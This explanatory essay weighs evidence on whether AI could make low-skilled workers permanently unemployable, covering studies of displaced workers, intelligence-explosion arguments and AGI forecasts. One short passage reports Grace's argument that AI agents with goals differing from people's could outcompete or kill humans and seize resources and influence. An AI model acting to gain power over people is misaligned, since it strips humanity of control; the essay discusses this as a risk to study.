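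The records also reflect limited use of AI. The Census Bureau estimates that about 20% of US firms use it, and many of those use it for only one or two purposes. Small effects so far are therefore weak evidence about what will happen when most firms use much more capable systems.

### Signs that would count

The clearest sign of workers becoming permanently unemployable would be a lasting fall in the share of low-skilled adults aged 25 to 54 who are working or looking for work. Most people that age have finished school and haven't yet retired. The fall may not show up in the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Researchers would need to group people by skills or education, since grouping them by occupation leaves out people without jobs.

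Evidence that AI was making low-skilled adults unemployable would have to show their employment falling faster as AI spread, and falling more than that of other people the same age. A fall alone wouldn't be enough, because labor force participation among American men without degrees had been falling for decades before ChatGPT, and illness, benefits and caring for relatives also keep people out of work.

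Longer periods without work would also be evidence that workers are becoming unemployable, especially if pay were falling at the same time. When pay holds steady, people may be out of work for longer because employers are slow to cut wages or because applicants are waiting for better offers. If people couldn't get hired even for jobs paying barely more than the wage floor, despite being willing to take them, it would probably mean that employers valued their work at less than the floor.

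Comparing places could help identify the cause of job losses. If machines were displacing people by doing their work for less than the minimum wage, low-skilled workers should lose jobs first where that minimum is highest, such as in states where it is $16 an hour.

If the share of displaced workers who found any job kept falling, even among those willing to change occupations and move, that would be much stronger evidence of unemployability than former clerks failing to find clerical work.

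A recession could produce several of these signs for a few years, so they would have to persist after the economy recovered. Berger, who is fairly confident that AI won't cause lasting mass unemployment, defines it as joblessness at least as bad as in 2009–13 but lasting longer. If employers started hiring low-skilled people again once workers became scarce, as they did in the 2010s, those people would not have been permanently unemployable.

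## What happened to workers displaced by earlier technologies

Most people who lost jobs to earlier machines or to cheap imports found other work, though many earned less for years afterward. Some stopped working, especially older and low-paid workers. The main studies don't show how many never worked again, because their records cover only part of a working life.

Displaced workers who never worked again weren't necessarily unemployable, because some may have been ill or retired early. None of these studies measured whether any employer would have paid displaced workers at least their wage floor.

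### Lower pay

*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) follows people in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same firm for at least six years and left between 1980 and 1986, when the firm was closing or had shrunk by at least 30%. It compares their earnings with those of people who stayed at one firm throughout.

From 1974 to 1979, workers who later lost their jobs at the end of 1981 earned about $2,800 a year less than those who stayed. By 1986, the gap was about $8,000. If the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, losing their jobs cost them about $5,200 a year, or 24% of their earlier earnings. For displaced workers as a whole, the average loss was still about 25% five years after they left.

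Long-serving workers lost a lot of income even when they found new jobs in the same industry, perhaps because some of their skills were useful only to their old employer, or because that employer had paid unusually well. But they made up only about 18% of displaced workers nationally, and newer employees probably lost less.

Losses were smaller in some other states. In Connecticut, workers affected by mass layoffs earned up to 15% less six years later, according to *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*. *Using Unexpected Recalls to Examine the Long-Term Earnings Effects of Job Displacement* compared Massachusetts workers who lost their jobs for good in the early 1990s with others whose employers unexpectedly took them back. A decade later, the first group still earned 11–17% less.

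Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. The workers they studied lost their jobs for many reasons, including recessions and foreign competition. They used online job ads to measure how quickly employers in each occupation were asking for new computer and software skills. According to the Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, workers displaced from the fastest-changing occupations lost the most earnings, mainly because they had to switch occupations.

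A displaced bookkeeper, for example, might find that bookkeeping jobs now require software she has never used. She takes a job that still uses her old skills but pays less. Her wage ceiling has fallen but is still above her wage floor.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T then began installing machines that let customers dial their own calls, and by 1940 these machines served more than half of the US network. AT&T usually converted each smaller city all at once, but converted different cities at different times, so researchers can compare cities that had switched with similar ones that hadn't.

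*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses census and family-tree records to trace what telephone operators were doing ten years after their cities switched to dial service. It compares them with operators in cities that hadn't switched and with similar women from the same neighborhoods who had other jobs.

Automation made telephone operators about 4 percentage points less likely to be working a decade later. Those over 25 when it happened were about 7 points less likely to be working. Operators who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. Many women left work after marrying in those years, so a large share of operators would have stopped working even without automation.

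A government survey from the time found that, a year after 78 telephone operators in two cities lost their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs outside the industry, in places such as shops, offices and factories. Many of the women had spent time unemployed and were earning less than before.

#### Women who came later

Young women who entered the job market after the switch did much better. The number working as operators fell by 50–80%, which removed nearly 2% of the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in these cities, but the share of these women with any job barely changed. The estimate is imprecise, so it is possible, though unlikely, that their total employment fell by the full number of operator jobs lost.

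More of these women became typists, secretaries and waitresses instead. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as evidence that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. They found no sign that young women's wages fell, though wage records from the period are limited.

The economy therefore replaced the lost jobs more successfully than it re-employed the people who had held them. A city's employment rate could look normal ten years later even though some of its former operators had left the workforce because of the machines.

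### Chinese imports and industrial robots

Cheap imports can affect a factory worker much as a cheap machine does, because both let someone else supply what she makes at a lower price. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tracks local areas and individual workers between 2000 and 2019, as US imports from China grew, and compares places that faced more Chinese competition with places that faced less.

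An area lost manufacturing jobs equal to about 1.4% of its original working-age population for each standard deviation of additional exposure to imports. By 2019 it had gained other jobs equal to about 3.5% of that population. But young people and immigrants took most of the new jobs, many of which were in low-paying industries such as shops and restaurants. Former manufacturing workers accounted for less than 6% of the growth. The share of working-age adults with a job was still about one percentage point lower than in less exposed areas, because the population had grown too.

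People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 were about one percentage point less likely to have a job in 2010 if they lived in a more exposed area. Most of that gap had closed by 2019:

| Where they worked in 2019 | Effect of greater exposure, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing in the same area | −1.19 |
| Any job in another area | −1.63 |
| Other work in the same area | +2.49 |
| All jobs | −0.33 |

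Better-paid workers recovered more fully. The top third of earners were almost as likely to have a job in 2019 as similar workers elsewhere, while employment had fallen sharply among the bottom third. Among people who had started in low-paying manufacturing industries, about half of the initial drop remained. This is relevant to the claim about below-average workers, although low pay isn't the same as low ability.

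Industrial robots also reduced local employment. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42% (cited in Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026, *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*). In a town where 1,000 of 1,600 adults have jobs, each robot would mean about three fewer people working. These are local totals, so they don't show whether those people later found work or whether robots created jobs in other towns.

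### How many never worked again

The best clue comes from the Pennsylvania study, in which about a quarter of the long-serving workers who left their firms never appeared in the state's earnings records again. Some had moved to another state or become self-employed, while others were probably out of work. Jacobson and colleagues couldn't tell these groups apart, so they excluded both from their estimate. Counting them all as earning nothing would have raised the estimated earnings loss from about 25% to 40%.

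At most about a quarter of these workers never found another job. The true share was probably lower, because the records end in 1986 and some people who hadn't worked by then could have found jobs later. But the one-quarter figure leaves out people who found a job, lost it and never found another.

The table compares how common the different outcomes were:

| Workers | Lower pay | Not working years later | Never worked again |
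|---|---|---|---|
| Long-serving workers in Pennsylvania | About 25% lower on average after five years | Not measured | At most about 25% by 1986 |
| Telephone operators | 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation, if working | 4 points more likely after ten years, or 7 points if over 25 | Not measured |
| Factory workers facing more imports | More likely to leave high-paying industries | 1 point more likely in 2010, 0.3 points in 2019 | Not measured |

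The figures for operators and factory workers measure how much automation or imports changed the outcome. Many other people in both groups were out of work for unrelated reasons.

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) reports that displaced workers also tend to retire earlier than others, and it found evidence that displaced men in Pennsylvania had a higher risk of death. Early retirement makes unemployability hard to measure. A 58-year-old who can't find a job may call herself retired after a year, even though she would have taken any job that paid the minimum wage. If working life ends at 65, she also needs only seven years without work to be permanently jobless, compared with 40 for a 25-year-old.

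### Retraining

Job training seems to help workers from occupations exposed to AI. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared each person who received federally funded training from 2012 to 2023 with a similar person who received only job-search help. The most common exposed occupations were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

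Trainees from these more exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the people they were matched with, or roughly 15% of what the average trainee earned before. This gain was about 25% smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations. Those who trained for jobs highly exposed to AI gained less, about $1,040 per quarter.

Caseworkers helped decide who received training. If they chose people with better prospects, the study would overstate the benefit, because matching can account only for recorded differences.

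A more serious problem for judging unemployability is that the study includes only people who had earnings in each of the three quarters before the program and each of the three after it. Suppose 100 people finish a course, and 60 find jobs that pay 15% more while 40 never work again. The study would count only the 60, so the course would look as good as one where all 100 found jobs that pay 15% more.

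In a later version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. Most of the increase came from workers moving into occupations less exposed to AI. The least exposed workers in the data included movers, packagers and industrial truck drivers, whose jobs cheap robots could take over.

The first version also found that most of the benefit came in years when employers were short of workers. Training may therefore help least when displacement is widespread and many people are competing for the remaining jobs.

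### The comparison with horses

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 but only about 3 million in 1960, because engines had become a cheaper way to pull plows and wagons. The economist Wassily Leontief and others have argued that machines could replace human workers in the same way.

The cost of feed, stabling and care sets something like a wage floor for a working horse. Once a tractor could plow a field for less than that, a farmer had no reason to keep a plow horse, even a free one.

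Comparing workers to horses is useful mainly as a warning about relying on past experience. Steam engines and railways took over many of horses' jobs in the nineteenth century, but demand for horses kept growing. Someone in 1900 could have concluded from this that there would always be work for horses, but the internal combustion engine could do many more of their jobs than steam could.

Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that people, unlike horses, can move to new and more complex tasks. If the economy keeps creating new tasks that people do better than machines, automation can continue without reducing employment. Their argument fits the growth of new occupations since 1940 and what happened after AT&T replaced its operators.

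But people would lose this advantage if machines could learn new tasks as quickly and as well as people, at no greater cost. Companies could then automate each new task as soon as they created it.

#### People who learn slowly

People who learn slowly could lose this advantage sooner than others. Suppose a quick learner needs 3 months to learn a new job and a slow learner needs 18. How long each can work in the job depends on when machines take it over:

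| Machines take over after | Quick learner works for | Slow learner works for |
|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 57 months | 42 months |
| 24 months | 21 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 0 months |
| 3 months | 0 months | 0 months |

Suppose a slow learner needs 18 months to train for a new job. If machines take over new jobs after a year, she never finishes training, while a quick learner can keep moving from one job to the next. Even if machines take two years, she might not be hired, because few employers would train someone for 18 months to get 6 months of work. The claim about below-average workers depends on this version of the horse argument, which doesn't require machines to learn faster than everyone.

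Another advantage of machines is that their skills can be copied. The parcel-sorting robots in Shenzhen took about half a year to match a skilled worker, and a person could probably learn that job much faster. But if the robots' skills transfer to other parcel centers, the company pays for most of that learning only once, while each new employee has to learn the job from the beginning.

Some evidence suggests that weaker workers adapt less well. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), an earlier version of the telephone study, reviews research on declining occupations and reports that lower-skilled workers tend to suffer larger losses. But they may lose more because they have less savings, have fewer contacts or face worse local job markets, rather than because they learn slowly. Older telephone operators also did worse than younger ones, probably because they had more invested in the job.

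Slow learners may not need new kinds of jobs. A displaced clerk could move into an old occupation, such as cleaning, cooking or caring for people, if robots still couldn't do the work. People also learn at different speeds in different fields, so someone who struggles with a software course may pick up gardening quickly.

AI could also help people learn faster. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite a study of an AI assistant that raised workers' productivity by 15% on average, with the largest gains among less experienced and lower-skilled workers. If an assistant cut the slow learner's training from 18 months to 6, she could work for 6 months in a job that machines took over a year after she started training. But the same improvement in AI might also let machines do the job alone sooner.

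As of mid-2026, AI models still seemed to learn little from experience. As long as that is true, even workers who learn slowly may have time to learn new work and do it.

### What earlier machines left for people to do

Earlier technologies left most kinds of work untouched. A telephone switch couldn't type a letter or wait tables, and a welding robot couldn't look after a child. Displaced workers had other jobs to move to, and the main obstacles to taking them were distance, training and pay. Their experience can't show what happens when machines take over most of the alternatives at the same time.

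Liu and Papanikolaou (2025) point out that there is limited systematic evidence on how even ordinary technologies affect labor demand in the long run.

Earlier automation was also often slow. According to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone switching, partly because so much of its business depended on the operators. Slow change gives workers time to retire and lets young people choose other careers. If 100 clerks are spread evenly over 40-year careers, two or three retire each year. Retirements can cover all the losses if machines replace the jobs gradually over 40 years, but if the change takes five years, only about 12 clerks retire and the other 88 need other work.

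In cities where manufacturing dominated or the Great Depression had reduced demand, Feigenbaum and Gross found that other jobs for young women didn't seem to make up for the lost telephone operator jobs. These cities came closer to the case where displaced workers have few alternatives. But the alternatives were scarce because too few employers were hiring young women, not because machines had taken over those jobs too. Hiring could pick up when the economy recovered or new industries arrived.

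## Whether mass unemployability would come before superintelligence

AI may automate its own research, and become superintelligent, before machines can replace most low-skilled workers. AI research is mostly done on computers, whereas many low-skilled jobs require manual dexterity and social skills. Mass unemployability is more likely to come first if AI research slows down while cheap robots spread. Forecasts of when AI will reach various levels of capability differ by decades, and few address permanent unemployability.

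### Why superintelligence might come first

Karnofsky thinks people underestimate how capable machines would have to be to keep anyone out of work for good. If trucks drove themselves, more than 3 million Americans would need new jobs, but he expects they would find them. These workers would be permanently unemployable only if machines outperformed them at essentially every task an employer might pay for.

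He lists work that could be hard to automate, such as caring for people who want human company, intricate manual work, interviewing neighbors, and producing training data for tasks that AI does poorly. If richer customers wanted food from small, picturesque farms, those farms might hire more people. Such jobs could pay well, because automation elsewhere would leave customers with more to spend.

Karnofsky sees a "solid chance" that AI able to do everything successful scientists and engineers do will come before AI that makes low-skilled workers unemployable, because the former might not need the same dexterity or social skills. He suspects that people who expect the opposite order assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI.

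Karnofsky slightly overstates how capable a machine must be to replace a worker. It can replace her without outperforming her if it does acceptable work for less than her wage floor. Displaced workers also need enough openings in the remaining jobs. A tenth of the US labor force is about 17 million people, and if they all competed for care and farm jobs, pay could fall below their wage floor. But robots would have to take over most cleaning, cooking and repair work before these workers had so few options, and that is far beyond what robots can do now.

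AI that automates science isn't necessarily superintelligent, so his argument also requires automated research to produce superintelligence before less capable machines spread through the rest of the economy.

#### Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky argued for that step in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, written a few years after the 2008–09 recession. He considered a future in which machines slowly pass the equivalent of IQ 70, 80 and 90, leaving more and more people unable to do any task more cheaply than a machine. On wages, he deferred to the economist Robin Hanson, who expected them to rise at first, as computers made people more productive, and eventually to fall as fast as computer prices.

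But Yudkowsky guessed that this future wouldn't happen. He argued that once an AI was intelligent enough to improve itself, it would go far beyond the human level in an "intelligence explosion". Employers take time to adopt a new technology, but an AI could rewrite its own code whether or not they had adopted it.

The point about adoption still seems right. An AI company can use a new model for research as soon as training ends, while a hotel chain might need years to replace its cleaners with robots.

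His prediction about the path of progress has proved less accurate. He thought human programmers wouldn't gradually improve broad AI past the equivalent of IQ 90, 100 and 110. AI systems now read and do arithmetic better than most adults, and companies have improved and sold them for years without an intelligence explosion. However, these systems still fail at most long projects, so they may not have reached the threshold he had in mind.

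#### Unemployment and extinction

Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that unemployment and extinction from AI largely share a cause. If AI agents are better than people at everything and have different goals, people will lose resources and influence to them. The agents might kill everyone deliberately, or they might gain the advantage in familiar ways, by outcompeting people as workers, investors and political strategists.

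Grace finds it implausible that people would be unemployable but still able to compete in politics. She accepts that one disaster could happen without the other. AI that cared about people could take their jobs and still look after them, and a very capable AI could kill people who still had jobs.

Grace's argument is about AI that surpasses everyone. AI that only matched a below-average worker could leave the data-entry clerk without work while other people still ran companies and governments. For more capable AI, though, the argument suggests that mass unemployability might not be a separate stage that gives people time to adjust before the greater danger.

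### The case for mass unemployability first

Mass unemployability could come first even if AI research never stopped. The argument goes like this:

1. AI and robots become good enough to do most ordinary jobs before they can do all of the work in research.
2. Companies use them mainly for ordinary jobs, because that is where most of the money is.
3. Research runs into limits, so the best systems improve slowly.
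4. Meanwhile, machines that can do ordinary jobs keep getting cheaper, until they cost less than the wage floor.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defend the first three steps. They estimate that public and private R&D accounts for only about 20% of US labor productivity growth since 1988. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor. They therefore expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary work.

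That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether mass unemployability or superintelligence would come first. A company could sell 95% of its computing to customers who automate office work and still automate its own research with the other 5%.

Their argument about abilities is more relevant to which would come first. Erdil and Barnett looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. The others involve, for example, handling toxic materials, using laboratory equipment or directing long studies. They found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have automated many routine jobs.

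But medical research is a poor guide to AI research, which rarely requires handling physical materials such as tissue samples. AI researchers also have to manage long projects and notice when a result looks wrong, and models were still bad at this when Epoch tested them on its own research in November 2026. An AI that could run a research project for months could probably do the clerk's old job too, but it wouldn't necessarily be able to clean a hotel room. Erdil and Barnett's argument is therefore stronger for desk jobs than for the manual jobs that displaced desk workers might take.

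#### Limits on computing

Even if AI did all the thinking in AI research, it would still need computing power to test its ideas. Erdil and Barnett point out that the computing used for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing about three- to fourfold a year. These similar growth rates suggest that experiments matter, though they don't show how much.

The effect of a computing shortage depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, a shortage of one input limits output however much there is of the other. In a simple version of the standard formula, where researchers (R) and computing (C) both start at 1 and matter equally:

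speed of research = (½Rᵖ + ½Cᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/elasticity

Erdil and Barnett cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing. With that value, an unlimited number of AI researchers would make research only about five times faster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, which would raise the limit to about 30 times today's pace.

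Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, and Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI itself. They think an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely but don't rule it out. Even a fivefold speedup would fit ten years of research at today's pace into two, so limited computing power wouldn't guarantee a long delay.

#### Limits on dividing up research

Research may also be hard to divide among millions of AI researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two teams doing identical research discover no more than one team would. More researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and combine the results.

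Some steps also have to wait for others. Trammell argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Training an AI model has the same problem, because many of its computations need the results of earlier ones. If 20 days of a 100-day research project go on steps that can only happen in order, unlimited researchers could cut the project to 20 days but no further, unless someone found a way to shorten those steps.

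What happens next depends on how quickly people and AIs get better at dividing up research:

- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, limits on dividing it don't prevent an intelligence explosion.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, research may speed up without continuing to accelerate.

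Trammell doesn't predict which of these will happen, and says researchers have barely studied the question. AIs doing research may be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others have learned. But copies of one model tend to share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

These limits would slow progress toward superintelligence more than they would slow the spread of existing machines. Once a company has a robot that can clean hotel rooms, it can build more without discovering anything new. But somebody has to invent that robot first, and limits on research could delay that too.

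### How long the gap might last

Readers of Ord's essay argued about which of his milestones would come first. One reader thought AI would probably double the pace of technological progress before it made half of people permanently unemployable. The reader also found it plausible that AI would become powerful enough to take over the world only years after both. But the reader added that companies might make half of people unemployable first if they pushed language models and robots far enough.

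A second reader thought the gap before superintelligence would be very short. If half of people were unemployable and technology was advancing at twice its old speed, AIs would probably be doing the conceptual work of AI research more than 100 times as fast as people do now. The reader also thought ten years of human thinking about algorithms, plus a month of training, would be enough to take AI from the level of the best humans to far beyond it. At 100 times the speed, the thinking and training together would take a little over two months.

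The answer changes a lot with the assumed speed:

| Speed of thinking compared with today | Time for ten years of thinking and a month of training |
|---|---|
| 100 times | About 2 months |
| 10 times | 1 year and 1 month |
| 5 times | 2 years and 1 month |
| 2 times | 5 years and 1 month |

The first reader doubted the 100-fold speedup. If 40% of people were still employable, AI must still do some important things badly, perhaps including the thinking that research needs. Machines with very uneven abilities might do most ordinary work for a few years without transforming research. Another reader expected automated researchers to use up the easier improvements and then wait for better chips. The second reader replied that, over seven years, improvements other than hardware had cut the cost of training a small language model about 100-fold, and that many more probably remained. By the end,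 the first reader was less certain.

The evidence on uneven ability supports parts of both views. AI can prove famous theorems and still be unable to do a researcher's whole job, as the first reader supposed. But AI is also better at mathematics than at folding laundry, as one would expect from Karnofsky's argument. If that pattern lasts, AI could automate AI research while most cleaners and carers still have jobs. People who can only do desk work are the most likely to become unemployable first.

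#### Whether robots arrive in time

For mass unemployability to come first, the gap has to be long enough for robots to become capable and cheap, and for factories to build millions of them. In the invented examples below, software can do most desk work in year 0, and factories need eight years to build enough robots:

| Capable, cheap robots appear | Enough robots are at work | Superintelligence arrives | What comes first |
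|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | Year 13 | Year 20 | Mass unemployability, by seven years |
| Year 5 | Year 13 | Year 6 | Superintelligence |
| Year 15 | Year 23 | Year 20 | Superintelligence |

The dates of mass unemployability and superintelligence are linked, because faster AI research would bring superintelligence sooner and also improve the software that controls robots. But it would do less to speed up the building of robot factories, so rapid research progress probably makes superintelligence more likely to come first.

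In 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks would be available for around $20,000 by 2030. That would be an important step, but a robot sold at that price might still be unable to replace a worker. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, argues that technologies such as home electricity and shipping containers each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to reshape the world's economy. AI software has spread faster, but if robots took even half as long, superintelligence could arrive first at any point in those 25 or more years.

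A short gap also makes "permanently" hard to define. If a 25-year-old clerk becomes unable to find any job three years before superintelligence arrives, whether she ever works again depends on what superintelligence does to the economy. We can't learn that from evidence about today's machines and employers.

### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Most forecasts about timing concern AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. It ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

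- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by their median date gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

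A clerk could lose her job long before AI met this definition, because she isn't a 90th-percentile professional. AI could also meet the definition without threatening her job, because a system that cost $100 an hour would count as AGI even if a person cost $20, and no employer would use it to save money on her work. The definition also leaves out physical jobs.

The panel may also underestimate how fast AI will progress. Experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability. The best result when the survey began was an hour and a half. Before the survey closed, METR had measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

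Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects faster progress. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI, which he expected three to six years later, would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. In November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg.

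Legg's forecast is one of the few that imply how long the gap might be. In that forecast, AI would be able to do typical desk work at least three years before it matched the greatest scientists. Superintelligence would presumably come later. That might be long enough for companies to replace many desk workers, but probably not for factories to build tens of millions of robots.

Ord collects several other forecasts. The table puts some of them next to the institute's panel:

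| Who | What they forecast | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| Experts on the institute's panel | AGI as defined above, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

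The years aren't directly comparable, and they don't show how unsure the forecasters are. Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, and Ord's runs from 3 to 100 years after early 2026.

Ord also describes surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which thousands of AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. The 80% ranges for the combined answers stretched from years to centuries. These estimates are for when machines could replace everyone, but below-average workers could become unemployable earlier.

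### Forecasts of what will happen to jobs

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a prediction that can be checked by mid-2030. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei's emphasis has changed several times since then. At a May 2026 event with the head of JPMorgan Chase (also covered by Fortune, 2026), Amodei suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people might do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. A month later he said lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property" of the technology.

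Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, made a milder forecast in July 2026. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory had seen no significant effect of AI on the US labor market and didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. One of his reasons was that no occupation in the Labor Department's database had all its tasks handled by Anthropic's model Claude.

According to Ord, Amodei has also predicted that AI systems resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly will by 2030. Amodei therefore expects heavy job losses and AI at least close to superintelligence in the same few years, so his forecasts give little support to the idea that mass unemployability would come well before superintelligence.

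#### Anthropic's scenarios to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues for the Anthropic Institute (September 2026), models three scenarios for the US economy to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the substantial scenario, it makes the economy about 8% larger than it would otherwise be. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs is unemployed.

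Even in the extreme scenario, displaced office workers have other jobs they could move into. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, but pay in all other jobs is 34% higher, so a clerk who managed to find work in a warehouse might end up better off.

That result depends heavily on what the model leaves out. It doesn't allow for rapid advances in robotics. It also assumes that everyone in the same group of occupations earns the same wage, so it can't show what happens to below-average workers. And it omits some of the ways automation and research could speed each other up, so it can't produce an intelligence explosion. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults. When the median answers are put into the model, the result is close to the substantial scenario, with 4% fewer cognitive jobs by 2030.

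#### Economists' forecasts if AI advances rapidly

The survey most relevant to unemployability is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It asked people to assume a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI surpasses all customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. In this scenario, the machines do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026.

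Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. If it happened, the median economist expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. About half of the fall by 2050 would be due to AI, equivalent to around 10 million jobs.

Even with machines that could do the clerk's job and many manual ones, these economists expected most adults to remain in the labor force. This is evidence against capable machines quickly leading to mass unemployability. But the scenario describes what machines can do, not how widely employers use them, and machines that cost as much as people wouldn't necessarily undercut the wage floor. The economists were also very unsure, with an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation in 2050.

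Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

### Why few forecasts address permanent unemployability

Forecasting questions work best when someone can check the answers within a few years. Nobody can check whether a 30-year-old will ever work again until she is close to retirement, so forecasters tend to predict test results, unemployment or labor force participation instead.

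Forecasters could more usefully ask what share of people aged 25 to 54 who lose their jobs in 2030 will still want work in 2035 but be unable to find any, even at the minimum wage. This wouldn't cover a whole working life, but they could learn the answer in 2035.

#### Commercial interests

Several of these forecasters have money at stake. Amodei runs an AI company and Legg co-founded one. Predictions of rapid progress can attract investors and customers, though predictions of mass job losses can also lead to regulation. Anthropic pays McCrory, and its institute published the 2030 scenarios, but McCrory's views and the scenarios are both milder than Amodei's warnings.

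Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, according to the podcast page *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Mechanize could benefit if investors believed that AI's value will come from broad automation, which is a reason to check Erdil and Barnett's figures on research spending. Those figures come largely from public statistics and published studies.

Commercial interests don't seem to explain most of the disagreement. Karger and colleagues surveyed AI company employees and academic economists, and views differed much less between groups than within them.
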